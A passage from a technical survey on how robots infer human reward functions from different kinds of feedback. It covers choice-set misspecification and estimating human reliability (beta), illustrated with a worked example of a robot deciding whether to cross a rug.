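A press is stronger evidence when a push was also possible, as meta-choice predicts. The lower row shows how the same reasoning can mislead the robot. With the rewards in this example, an owner who minds about the rug does better to cancel the trip than to send the robot round, so the robot does not expect that owner to push. At $\beta_0 = 5$, a push therefore leads it to conclude that the owner does not mind at all. If the owner pushed only because the arm was nearer than the switch, the robot should instead believe with probability 0.87 that the owner minds.

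Jeon and colleagues tested both the benefit and the danger of treating the meta-choice as evidence in simulation. In a grid world with a goal and a patch of lava, a simulated person could correct the robot or turn it off. In one layout every possible correction led through the lava, so turning the robot off was the best choice, and a robot that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout a correction was best, and the robot learned from the person's decision not to turn it off that the goal was worth reaching. In both layouts this robot had lower regret in new environments than a robot that ignored the meta-choice. The advantage grew with $\beta_0$, from none at $\beta_0 = 0$.

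Jeon and colleagues then had the robot assume a wrong value of $\beta_0$, from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 randomly chosen reward functions. If the simulated person chose the kind of feedback with at least moderate care, the exact value had little effect on the robot's beliefs. The assumption that the choice was deliberate badly distorted those beliefs and led to high regret when the person chose at random. They advise dropping this assumption for people who turn out to be poor at choosing between kinds.

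A robot would first have to identify those people. The author response suggests that a robot could notice when no reward function explains a person's choices well. In the rug example, if the robot assumes $\beta_0 = 5$, the push has a probability of 0.001 under R1 and 0.05 under R2. Neither reward function explains the push well, but a single push is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

The simulated person in the lava world also chose between kinds of feedback using the same formula that the robot used to interpret those choices. One reviewer suggested an experiment on which kinds people actually choose, but the paper does not include one. According to a footnote, people may avoid a kind that takes more effort. Effort is therefore the obvious alternative explanation for any choice of kind, but the published formula leaves it out.

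### Averaging separate models

In 2025, Metz and colleagues simulated a wider mix of six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations, and preferences between such groups. Their ten environments included six simulated walking or swimming bodies, a robot arm and three driving tasks. For each kind, they generated about 10,000 examples and trained a separate reward model.

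They wrote the choice sets and grounding functions in the framework's terms and assumed an infinite $\beta$ for their main experiments. Their training departed from the framework in several places. They fitted ratings and descriptions by regression, and they compared each demonstration only with random behaviour instead of with everything else the person could have done.

Comparisons, the usual choice for training on human feedback, had no general advantage, and the two kinds based on descriptions usually led to the best behaviour. Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds by averaging the predictions of the separate reward models, both with and without giving more weight to the more certain ones. The combination matched the best single kind in HalfCheetah, an environment with a running two-legged figure, but in Walker2d, which has a walking figure, it did no better than the average single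 kind and sometimes did worse. In preliminary HalfCheetah runs, every pair of kinds that left out corrections, the weakest kind there, did better than either of its members alone, which suggests that it matters which kinds are combined.

The framework recommends combining feedback with the product rule rather than averaging reward models, and the rug example shows the difference. Suppose one reward model has learned from comparisons that a step on the rug carries an extra penalty of 2, while another has learned from a room with no rug and gives such a step no extra penalty. Averaging them gives an extra penalty of 1, which makes the short path and the detour equally good, so the robot no longer has a reason to keep off the rug. Under the product rule, feedback from the room with no rug has the same probability under R1 and R2, so it doesn't change the robot's belief. The mixed results of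 averaging are therefore not evidence against the product rule.

### Learning one reward function jointly

Baur and colleagues did use the product of the probabilities. In their system, MAVRL, one neural network estimates the reward and its uncertainty, and each kind of feedback adds a term for how probable it is under that estimate. They use the Boltzmann rule for comparisons and demonstrations, but they model ratings and stops separately, and not as choices between options. They therefore treat every kind of feedback as evidence about one reward function without claiming that every kind is a reward-rational choice. MAVRL also leaves out meta-choice and does not choose its own questions.

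On the small grids, training took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a standard sampling method that did no better. This partly answers a reviewer who suspected that a common form for all feedback would be too inefficient to use.

Scores again run from 0 for a random agent to 100 for a nearly optimal one. In the main test, the amount of each kind of feedback was fixed. On the grids, it was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration and 256 stops. The robot that used all four kinds therefore had much more feedback than any robot that used only one. Another version of the test gave every robot the same total, which was 64 items on the grids and 256 in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

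| Environment | Best single kind, fixed amounts | All four, fixed amounts | Best single kind, equal total | Best pair, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 95 | 100 | 70 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 76 | 46 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 101 | 112 |

In two other control tasks, nearly every robot scored close to 100 when the totals were equal.

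With equal totals, most of the advantage of using all four kinds disappears. On two of the grids, the mixture did clearly worse than the best single kind. Demonstrations and ratings together scored 99 on the grid with the cliff and 88 on the grid with the rare reward, but only 56 on the grid with the trap. This pair was picked afterwards as the best of six, so its scores somewhat overstate how well it works. Baur and colleagues conclude that the kinds complement each other and that the benefit depends on how informative each is in a given environment. A more cautious reading is that adding a second kind can help a great deal, but spreading a small amount of feedback over four kinds can waste it. Counting items also treats a full demonstration as no more work than one press of a button, so even the comparison with equal totals doesn't settle the reviewers' question about effort.

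Joint learning did better than averaging separately trained reward models. When Baur and colleagues compared the two, the joint method scored 100 on the grid with the cliff and 94 in Lunar Lander, while averaging scored 55 and 60.

Combining kinds of feedback also protected the robot from some wrong assumptions about the person. When the robot badly misjudged how readily its supervisor would press stop, adding the other three kinds raised its score from 29 to 100 on the cliff grid and from 20 to 90 on the grid with the rare reward. Wrong assumptions about comparisons or ratings did similarly little harm. Demonstrations were the exception, since the robot's scores fell to 38 and 50, even with the other kinds of feedback, when it assumed $\beta = 10$ for a demonstrator whose true value was 0.1.

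The product rule explains much of this, because it gives most weight to the source the robot trusts most. If the rug robot assumes $\beta = 10$ for a demonstration of the detour, the demonstration favours R1 by $e^{20}$ to 1, or nearly 500 million to 1. Cancelling it would take ten comparisons in favour of the short path at $\beta = 1$. Other feedback can therefore correct an error much more easily when the robot has assumed a low $\beta$ for the source of the error.

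### Choosing what to teach

In July 2026, Larian and colleagues studied how a teacher who knows the true reward function can pick the feedback that narrows down the robot's candidate reward functions fastest. They kept the framework's choice sets and grounding functions but used only the constraint version of the choice rule.

Unlimited comparisons provably leave fewer candidate reward functions than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops, unless the other kind already implies every ranking that comparisons could reveal. With limited feedback in a small grid world, however, demonstrations left the fewest candidates at every budget from 1 to 20 items, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more. This agrees with the earlier finding that demonstrations help most at first and comparisons later. Both studies simulated people who never err, so neither shows whether the order holds for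 people who make mistakes.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. For example, feedback given in a room without a rug may not reveal what the owner thinks of rugs. Their algorithm therefore picks the environments first, then the feedback within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 grid worlds and held back ten worlds in each set to measure regret. In one set, the robot it taught had no regret in the new worlds whichever kind of feedback it used, and in the other it had almost none. Feedback drawn at random under the same budget left more regret. The algorithm also needed fewer environments, for example an average of 4.3 instead of 5.2 for demonstrations in the first set.

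In their meta-choice model, Jeon and colleagues assume that people pick the kind of feedback that leads to the best behaviour in the present case, whereas this teacher picks whatever the robot will learn most from. An owner might let the robot walk towards the rug and then push it off, because a push will teach it more than cancelling the trip would. A robot that assumed the owner was choosing feedback to get the best behaviour in the present case would misread the push, even if the owner had chosen it carefully.

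## When the machine is wrong about the options

Suppose the rug robot's owner wrongly thinks the short path is blocked, perhaps because a chair stood there yesterday. The owner then chooses between the detour and the long detour, which are worth −1 and −3 whether or not the owner minds about the rug. With $\beta = 1$, the owner takes the detour 88% of the time under either hypothesis, so seeing it should leave the robot's belief in R1 at 0.50. A robot that is right about everything else but assumes the owner was choosing among all three paths moves to 0.87.

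The framework needs a choice set but has no procedure for finding one. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined what happens when the robot guesses the choice set wrong. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

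### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues compare the set of options the robot assumes the person has, $\mathcal{C}_R$, with the set the person actually has, $\mathcal{C}_H$. They then ask whether the option with the highest true reward across both sets is in $\mathcal{C}_R$, $\mathcal{C}_H$, or both.

| Class | Robot's set compared with the person's | Where the best option is |
|---|---|---|
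| A1 | Smaller, with only some of the person's options | In both sets |
| A2 | Larger, with all of the person's options and more | In both sets |
| A3 | Overlapping, each with options the other lacks | In both sets |
| B2 | Larger | Only in the robot's set |
| B3 | Overlapping | Only in the robot's set |

There is no B1, because the robot's smaller set cannot contain an option the person lacked. The table also leaves out cases where the best option is only in the person's set. A careful person would choose that option, and the robot would observe a choice outside its own set. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on some safe behaviour. Their classes therefore cover the errors that a single choice does not expose.

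When the owner thinks the short path is blocked, the error could be A2 or B2. If they mind about the rug, the detour is the best path anyway (A2), and the robot's belief of 0.87 is closer to the truth than the 0.50 it should have reached. If they don't mind, they have missed the best path (B2), and the robot becomes confident of the wrong hypothesis. The robot can't tell which case it is in without knowing whether the owner minds, which is what it was trying to learn.

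### Measuring the damage

Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, crossing squares that contain varying amounts of lava. It is given the reward for reaching the goal and has to learn the weights on lava and on each time step. The possible demonstrations were all the paths that would be best under at least one reward function. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets in each grid, which gave 24 runs. The simulated person always picked the best path in their own set. The robot used the Boltzmann rule to infer the weights from that path, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one.

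Regret here is the true reward lost by acting on the inference from the wrong set instead of the inference from the right set. Because the baseline is not the best possible behaviour, regret can be negative when the wrong set happens to move the robot's belief closer to the truth. The researchers also compared the entropy of the two beliefs, which measures how spread out a belief is. A robot is overconfident if its belief is less spread out than it would have been with the right set.

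| Class | Effect on confidence | Mean regret | Standard deviation of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Usually too confident | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Usually not confident enough | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Usually too confident | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Usually not confident enough | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | No clear tendency | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so having the wrong set of options often made no difference to how well the robot behaved. The B3 average of 2.06 comes from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half the total for all 24 runs, so the average is a poor guide to how bad a typical B3 error is, though it is evidence that these errors can occasionally be very bad. The B2 average is also uncertain, because it is less than two standard errors above zero.

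### How a robot can learn the opposite of the truth

Suppose the robot knows that its owner doesn't mind about the rug but is unsure whether they want a short trip or a long one. The robot thinks it equally likely that every step subtracts 1 from the reward or that every step adds 1. In fact, every step subtracts 1. The owner has overlooked both the short path and the ordinary detour, so they choose between the 8-step long detour and a 16-step wander around the room, and sensibly take the long detour.

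| Options the robot assumes, by number of steps | Belief that the owner wants a short trip |
|---|---|
| 8 and 16 (correct) | 0.9997 |
| 4, 6, 8 and 16 (class B2) | 0.98 |
| 4, 6 and 8 (class B3) | 0.02 |

In the bottom row, the owner has picked the longest path in the robot's set, so the robot infers that they like long trips. Adding the 16-step wander to the set reverses this conclusion, because an owner who liked long trips would have chosen it.

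This reversal happens when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In A3 the choice is the best option in both sets. In B2 the robot's set includes everything the person rejected, so if the person had any alternative, the set contains something worse than their choice. B3 is the only case where every alternative in the robot's set can be better than the choice.

Freedman and colleagues describe a similar case with lava. A person choosing between two very poor paths picks the one that touches slightly less lava. With a B2 set, the robot correctly learned that lava is bad but wrongly learned that long trips are good, because its set contained shorter paths with the same amount of lava. With a B3 set, in which the chosen path was both the longest and the one with the most lava, the robot learned that lava and long trips are both good.

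### Why A1 and A2 cancel

The averages for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Take two choice sets, $X$ and $Y$, from which the person would make the same choice $c$. Let $R(X, c)$ be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets $c$ as a choice from $X$ and acts on the result. If the person has $X$ and the robot assumes $Y$, then

$$\text{regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c) = -\,\text{regret}(Y, X)$$

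Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret, so if each pair is equally likely to occur in either order, the expected regret is zero.

In the rug example, suppose the owner cares about the rug, and let $X$ be the two detours and $Y$ all three paths. The owner takes the ordinary detour from either set. A robot that assumes $X$ gives R1 a probability of 0.50 and rates the short path and the ordinary detour equally. Suppose it breaks the tie by taking the short path, which is actually worth −3. A robot that assumes $Y$ takes the ordinary detour, worth −1. The regret is therefore −2 for wrongly assuming $Y$ and 2 for wrongly assuming $X$.

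The experiment adds little support to the theorem. Independent random draws would almost never produce two sets of results that mirror each other exactly, so the A1 and A2 runs probably used the same pairs with the roles swapped. The theorem also doesn't cover B2 and B3, where the person would choose differently if they had the robot's set. Real errors are also unlikely to be symmetric, because methods for learning from demonstrations traditionally assume that a person could have shown any trajectory the robot can follow, which makes the assumed set too large far more often than too small.

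### Assume more options or fewer

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They study people who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick. Suppose one of them wants to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the best they can manage spills three-quarters of it. If the robot assumes they could have shown any trajectory, including the many that spill less, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

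Jonnavittula and Losey analyse the case where $\beta$ is infinite, so that each rejected option becomes a constraint on the reward function. If the robot assumes too large a set of options, it adds constraints that the person's choice never supported, which can rule out the true reward function and leave the robot certain of a wrong one. If the set is too small, the robot only misses some constraints, so it never rules out the true reward function. At worst, the set contains only the demonstration and the robot learns nothing.

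Part of this protection remains when the robot uses a finite $\beta$, provided the person chooses carefully. Their choice is then the best option in the robot's smaller set, so the true reward function gives it a probability of at least $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of options in that set. With three options, a single demonstration can shift the odds against the true reward function by at most a factor of three. When the robot's set is too large, the shift has no such limit, because it grows exponentially with the reward of the options the person never had.

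When $\beta$ is finite, a robot whose set of options is too small can be too cautious or too confident, depending on which option is missing. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof that such a robot is too cautious depends on infinite $\beta$, so it is consistent with Freedman and colleagues' finding that robots in class A1 were usually overconfident. In the rug example, suppose the owner had all three paths and took the detour, so that the correct belief in R1 is 0.87. If the robot's set lacks the short path, its belief stays at 0.50, which is too cautious. If the set lacks the long detour instead, its belief rises to 0.88, which is slightly too confident. With infinite $\beta$, leaving out the long detour would have made no difference.

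Freedman and colleagues' advice conflicts less with Jonnavittula and Losey's than it seems to. A set that is too large produces an A2 or a B2 error, and a set that is too small produces A1. Freedman and colleagues' averages are −0.04 for A2, 0.23 for B2 and 0.04 for A1. Assuming too large a set is therefore slightly better than assuming too small a one if the person could have done the best thing, but worse if they could not, which is usually the case for the people Jonnavittula and Losey write about.

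One of Freedman and colleagues' experiments also counts against large sets. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people might because "goal" suggests the end of a task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so its set included one more path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person had to demonstrate a long path through lava, and the robot inferred that the person had rejected the safe path. This one extra option led to a regret of 0.67, though in a single constructed case.

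Both strategies avoid B3 if the robot carries them out correctly, because one set then contains the other. A designer who knows that people can do the task well has reason to assume a large set. If the designer doesn't know this, the small set is safer, but the robot learns more slowly. The experiments cannot show how much more slowly, partly because Jonnavittula and Losey measure regret against the best possible behaviour, so their figures are not comparable with those of Freedman and colleagues.

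### Building a small set

A robot could wait for its user to show everything they can do, but people mostly show their better options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user has two options, with rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta = 5$, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead generates alternatives from each demonstration in three ways:

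- It adds small random changes, as if the user's hand had slipped on the joystick.
- It looks for a similar path that needs fewer commands.
- It looks for a similar path in which the commands change less from moment to moment.

The paths that a clumsier or less attentive user might have produced usually spill more coffee than the demonstration, so the robot can infer that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

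Ten students tested the method by guiding a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. They had to move rubbish around an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm shook, and carry a cup that tilted whenever the arm moved sideways. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the robot using the method learned more accurate reward functions, and had lower regret, than one that assumed users could demonstrate any movement. It also did better than a robot that used only the random changes. Participants rated it significantly higher than both (p < 0.01).

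The researchers designed every task so that nobody could demonstrate it properly, as the method assumes, so the study does not show how the robot would treat a skilled user. If someone tilted the cup on purpose to water a plant, the robot might learn to keep it upright. The method also needs tuning to the environment. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies a related idea without a choice set, by considering actions that an imperfect teacher could have intended but did not show.

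### Working out what the person considered

The same problem arises in training language models. Zeng and colleagues list complete information about the menu of options as a limiting assumption in learning a reward function from demonstrations. Someone who writes an example answer has not weighed it against every answer they could have written. In a pairwise comparison, the person is shown both options, but Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that we cannot generally tell from the person's choices alone whether they were indifferent or failed to notice a difference.

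Economists call the options that a person weighs the consideration set. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, reviews ways of finding it. Asking people is costly, and they misremember. Another approach treats the set as unknown and averages over the possibilities. If the rug robot assigns an even chance to its owner believing the short path is blocked, seeing the detour raises the probability it assigns to R1 to 0.63. That lies between the 0.50 it would assign if it were sure the owner believed the path was blocked and the 0.87 if it were sure the owner believed the path was open. This approach becomes difficult as options are added, because even 20 options have more than a million possible sets.

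Guevara proposes building the set of options from those a person has chosen in the past. He proves that this recovers the right preferences from a large number of people with long records, if they follow the exponential choice rule and their choice probabilities never change. In simulations, about five past choices per person seemed to be enough, but the method failed when the attributes of the options varied from one occasion to the next. A robot usually faces such variation, because rooms change, and it has few people to learn from. If it has seen its owner take only the two detours, it will leave the short path out of the set. It will then learn nothing about the rug, even if the owner avoids the short path to protect it.

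A longer record may not help. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove that if shoppers' consideration sets don't change with prices, any population that overlooks some products makes the same choices as one that considers everything but values those products very little. An owner who thinks the short path is blocked and one who cannot bear footprints on the rug will both take the detours every day, in the same proportions. The robot can tell them apart only if it has a limit on how strong the dislike could be. Under R1, for example, an owner who knew the short path was open would have a 90% chance of taking it at least once in 20 crossings.

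The ambiguity doesn't matter for Bhattacharya and Martin's purpose. They want to know how much a price change hurts consumers, and they show that one can work this out from demand data without knowing what anyone considered. A robot has a harder problem because it can take the overlooked option. It needs to know whether crossing the rug would please or upset the owner, and the two explanations imply opposite answers.

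More assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. Bhattacharya and Martin point out that if a large enough subsidy would make almost everyone prefer a product, the people who still don't buy it cannot have considered it. The robot's equivalent would be an emergency in which anyone would run across the rug. Abaluck and Adams's *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2017) uses price changes instead. In standard models where people consider everything, raising hotel A's price affects demand for hotel B as much as raising B's price affects demand for A. This symmetry fails if a price change also affects which hotels people consider, and researchers can infer from the size of the asymmetry how likely people are to consider each one. In a laboratory experiment, the method recovered both preferences and consideration from final choices alone. But Bhattacharya and Martin show that the symmetry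 can also fail among people who consider everything, if the value of having money left over depends on which product they buy. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes only that people consider some minimum number of options. According to Guevara, such a weak assumption generally yields a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

A more direct approach is to use a language model to guess the options from general knowledge. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, gave a language model short stories, such as one about two people at a food truck who bite from the same burrito. The model usually listed two to four other things the pair might have done, such as fetching a knife or walking away. The researchers then applied the exponential choice rule to these options. In six experiments with 1,554 people,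 the resulting inferences about the characters' desires, surroundings and relationship correlated with participants' average judgements at about 0.99.

A short list is therefore enough to reproduce how observers interpret a choice. The correlation is weaker evidence that the language model found the right options, because simpler models using the same lists did much worse, and the researchers did not compare the lists with alternatives people came up with. They also describe the list as the options the observer considers, not the ones the characters had in mind. An observer who knows that the short path is open would list it, and so would misjudge the owner who thinks it is blocked.

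Online shopping leaves a better record of what a person could have seen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, have a language model read the web page where a shopper clicked and sort its contents into likely alternatives, secondary ones and irrelevant ones. The model uses these to infer the shopper's beliefs and then write a profile of the shopper. The tests measure how well the profile predicts things like the shopper's next action, personality and attitudes to shopping, but they do not directly check whether the shopper considered the options the model listed.

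A robot can also avoid some of the guesswork by showing people the options. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it could check the choice set with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. Suppose the rug robot has seen its owner take the detour, and now shows them both the detour and the short path and asks which is better. The owner, who doesn't mind about the rug and had thought the short path was blocked, picks the short path. If the robot had assumed from the start that all three paths were open, its belief in R1 ends at 0.48, so it is still almost undecided. If it had allowed a 50% chance of the misunderstanding, its belief ends at 0.18, close to the 0.12 it would have reached had it known about the misunderstanding.

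## How reliable the person is assumed to be

A robot that knows exactly which options its owner considered still has to decide how much weight to give the choice, and the rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets that weight. When the owner in the rug example picks the detour over the short path, the robot's belief in R1 rises from 0.5 to 0.55 if it assumes $\beta = 0.1$, to 0.88 at $\beta = 1$, and to over 0.9999 at $\beta = 5$. If the owner's true $\beta$ is 0.1, a robot that assumes 5 will be almost certain after one choice but wrong 45% of the time.

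With even starting odds, this overconfidence wouldn't change the robot's path, since at any positive $\beta$ it follows the answer. It matters when the robot has other evidence to weigh. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.9 in R1, and the owner then picks the short path:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Belief in R1 after the answer | Path the robot takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | Detour |
| 1 | 0.55 | Detour |
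| 5 | 0.0004 | Short path |

If the owner's true $\beta$ is 0.1, the robot in the bottom row has let a near-random answer overturn good evidence. The robot in the top row gives the answer too little weight if the true $\beta$ is 5, and would need 11 such answers to change its path.

Researchers often avoid the question by using one value throughout. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of training on human preferences, sets the equivalent parameter to 1 "for simplicity". Larian and colleagues use a single $\beta$ in the choice rule for every kind of feedback.

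### What choices reveal about beta

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards, so a careful player in a low-stakes game looks the same as a careless player in a high-stakes one. This ambiguity is often harmless when the robot learns from one kind of feedback, because doubling every reward leaves the best path unchanged. But combining two kinds requires knowing how reliable they are relative to each other.

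The robot can learn this ratio from choices if both kinds of feedback express the same reward function. Suppose only the short path and the detour are open, and the robot has watched its owner choose many times. The owner picks the detour 88% of the time when shown pictures and 73% of the time when steering with a joystick. The log odds are about 2 and 1, so $\beta$ is about twice as high for pictures as for the joystick, whatever the rewards are. A robot that assumed the same $\beta$ for both would give the joystick too much weight.

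Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, use the same principle to compare people. If several trainers share the same preferences, their choices reveal the ratios of their $\beta$s without any extra calibration data. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove what remains unknown. If two sets of rewards and coefficients predict the same comparisons, then for some constants $a \neq 0$ and $b$,

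$$r'(\xi) = a\, r(\xi) + b, \qquad \beta_k' = \beta_k / a \quad \text{for every person } k$$

The proof requires the comparisons to link all the trajectories, directly or through a chain. It also requires people to have judged some of the same pairs, so that each person is linked to the others.

The constant $a$ can be negative, which is more serious than an unknown scale. The data fit equally well if every reward is reversed and everyone who seemed helpful was choosing the worse option. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with zero reward everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so that the majority determines the direction. In simulations, their method found the right direction in all 200 runs when three people were reliable and one tended to answer backwards, but never when those numbers were swapped. So even the sign of the reward depends on assuming that most people are trying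 to help.

### Fitting beta on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues separate $\beta$ from the reward by giving people a reward function to act on. Because the robot knows this calibration reward, $r'$, only $\beta$ is unknown, and the robot picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \left[ \beta\, r'(\psi(c_i)) - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\left(\beta\, r'(\psi(c))\right) \right]$$

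For example, the robot could ask its owner to pretend that R1 is true and compare the short path with the detour 20 times. If the owner picks the detour 15 times, the odds are 3 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of 3 by 2, the difference in reward, gives $\hat{\beta} = 0.55$.

The method was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where the reward depends on the colour of each square. For each kind of feedback, a simulated person gave 20 responses to known rewards, and the robot then learned an unknown reward from 5 more. Regret was scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour. When the person was very unreliable, fitting $\beta$ led to much lower regret than assuming $\beta = 1$, and did about as well as knowing the true value. When the person was more reliable than $\beta = 1$ implies, assuming $\beta = 1$ worsened the robot's behaviour only a little, although the robot's estimates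 of the reward weights were less accurate.

### Why overestimating is worse

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry. The most useful concerns mistakes. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by a gap $g$, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of at most

$$\exp(-\hat{\beta}\, g)$$

An owner who cares about the rug but mistakenly chooses the short path over the detour loses 2 units of reward. After seeing that choice, the robot's probability that the owner cares about the rug can fall to 0.14 if it assumes $\hat{\beta} = 1$, and to 0.00005 if it assumes $\hat{\beta} = 5$. A robot that overestimates its owner's reliability can therefore almost rule out the truth after one mistake.

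Another proposition is that a robot becomes more confident as $\hat{\beta}$ increases, but the proof compares only the extremes. At zero the robot learns nothing, and at infinity it discards every reward function under which the choice was not the best. Confidence need not rise steadily in between. If the robot were deciding whether the penalty for a step on the rug was 2 or 4, an owner who chose the detour over the short path would raise its belief in 4 from 0.5 to 0.53 at $\hat{\beta} = 1$, but would leave it at 0.5 at infinity because the detour is the best choice under both penalties.

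The remaining proposition is that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is always among those that make the person's choices most probable, whatever $\hat{\beta}$ is. This is false as stated, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, so underestimation isn't guaranteed to be safe with a careful person. For example, a careful owner who doesn't care about the rug takes the short path, which has a probability of 0.87 under R2 at $\hat{\beta} = 1$. Another reward function, which adds 2 for each step on the rug, gives the same choice a probability above 0.99, so the robot would favour that function over R2.

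A weaker claim does hold. If the robot underestimates how reliable a careful person is, it may learn more slowly or each choice may skew its belief slightly, but no single choice can count against the true reward function as heavily as a mistake can when $\hat{\beta}$ is too high. This is because the true reward function gives a careful person's choice among $n$ options a probability of at least $1/n$.

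In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method for learning from demonstrations did best with small amounts of data when it was set to underestimate the expert's reliability, $\beta$. The effect of $\beta$ depended on the amount of data, so this result supports assuming a low value at the start of learning, but not keeping it low permanently.

### When mistakes are not random

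A single coefficient describes how often people err but not in which direction. Ghosal and colleagues therefore simulated three kinds of biased person. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards. An extremal person pays attention mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. An optimistic person overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimistic version of the same model underestimates it. All of them chose with $\beta = 1$, but relative to their own distorted estimate of each action's value.

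For demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ reduced regret with myopic and extremal people but not with optimistic ones. When a person was both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$, and 0.05 when the robot was given the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures could be noise. In many of the other tests, regret was still much higher with a fitted $\beta$ than when the robot was given the exact bias.

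Part of the benefit of fitting the value seems to come from trusting the person less. With myopic demonstrators, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought performance closer to that of the fitted value, and raising it to 5 made performance worse. A designer who cannot fit the value could therefore get some of the benefit by assuming a low one.

Optimism was harder because the best-fitting $\beta$ varied more from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards didn't transfer well. For strong optimists, no reward function reproduced the behaviour closely. With extreme myopia, the choice rule could describe the person's behaviour well, but many reward functions described it equally well, so the robot could not identify the true one.

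### Which kind of feedback tells more

The value of $\beta$ also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when people were reliable, but comparisons gave more when people were unreliable, even if $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of feedback.

A demonstration lets the person choose from every option, including many that reveal little about the reward. An unreliable person often picks one of those. A comparison can leave them out. To see this in the rug example, suppose the room has ten long detours instead of one, each worth −3 under both hypotheses. Starting from even odds, the expected information gains in bits are:

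| $\beta$ for both kinds | Compare the short path and the detour | Demonstrate the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 5 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the owner demonstrates one of the long detours about 80% of the time, and the robot learns very little from it. At $\beta = 5$, either kind of feedback leaves the robot almost certain which of its two hypotheses is correct, and a demonstration could be more informative only if the robot had more than two.

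This qualifies the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, which the experiment by Jeon and colleagues supported only for people who never make mistakes. Comparisons are a better start for people who demonstrate badly, but only if the robot can find a useful pair to show. This gets harder in Ghosal and colleagues' toy example as the number of things a person might care about grows, because any one comparison is more likely to be about something irrelevant.

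A wrong $\beta$ can therefore mislead a robot both when it chooses a question and when it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with $\beta = 0.1$ for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and a robot that assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the values used to choose questions mattered most, because it led the robot to ask for comparisons. In another test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the robot assumed 10 for all three. This time, correcting the values used to interpret the answers mattered more.

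### Seven people and a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people. Each participant received five reward functions in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. The grid ran at six steps a second, and if a participant did not press a key in time, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. Participants had unlimited time for the comparisons and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

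For each reward function, the researchers fitted $\beta$ on the other four and compared the result with that from assuming $\beta = 1$. Fitting significantly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

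The pattern fits the simulations, but the study is small. Its 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent, and the p-values may be too low. The awkward controls also made it likely that a robot assuming equal reliability would do badly. The study shows that measuring $\beta$ can help when one kind of feedback is much harder to give, but not how often this happens with ordinary interfaces.

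### Different people

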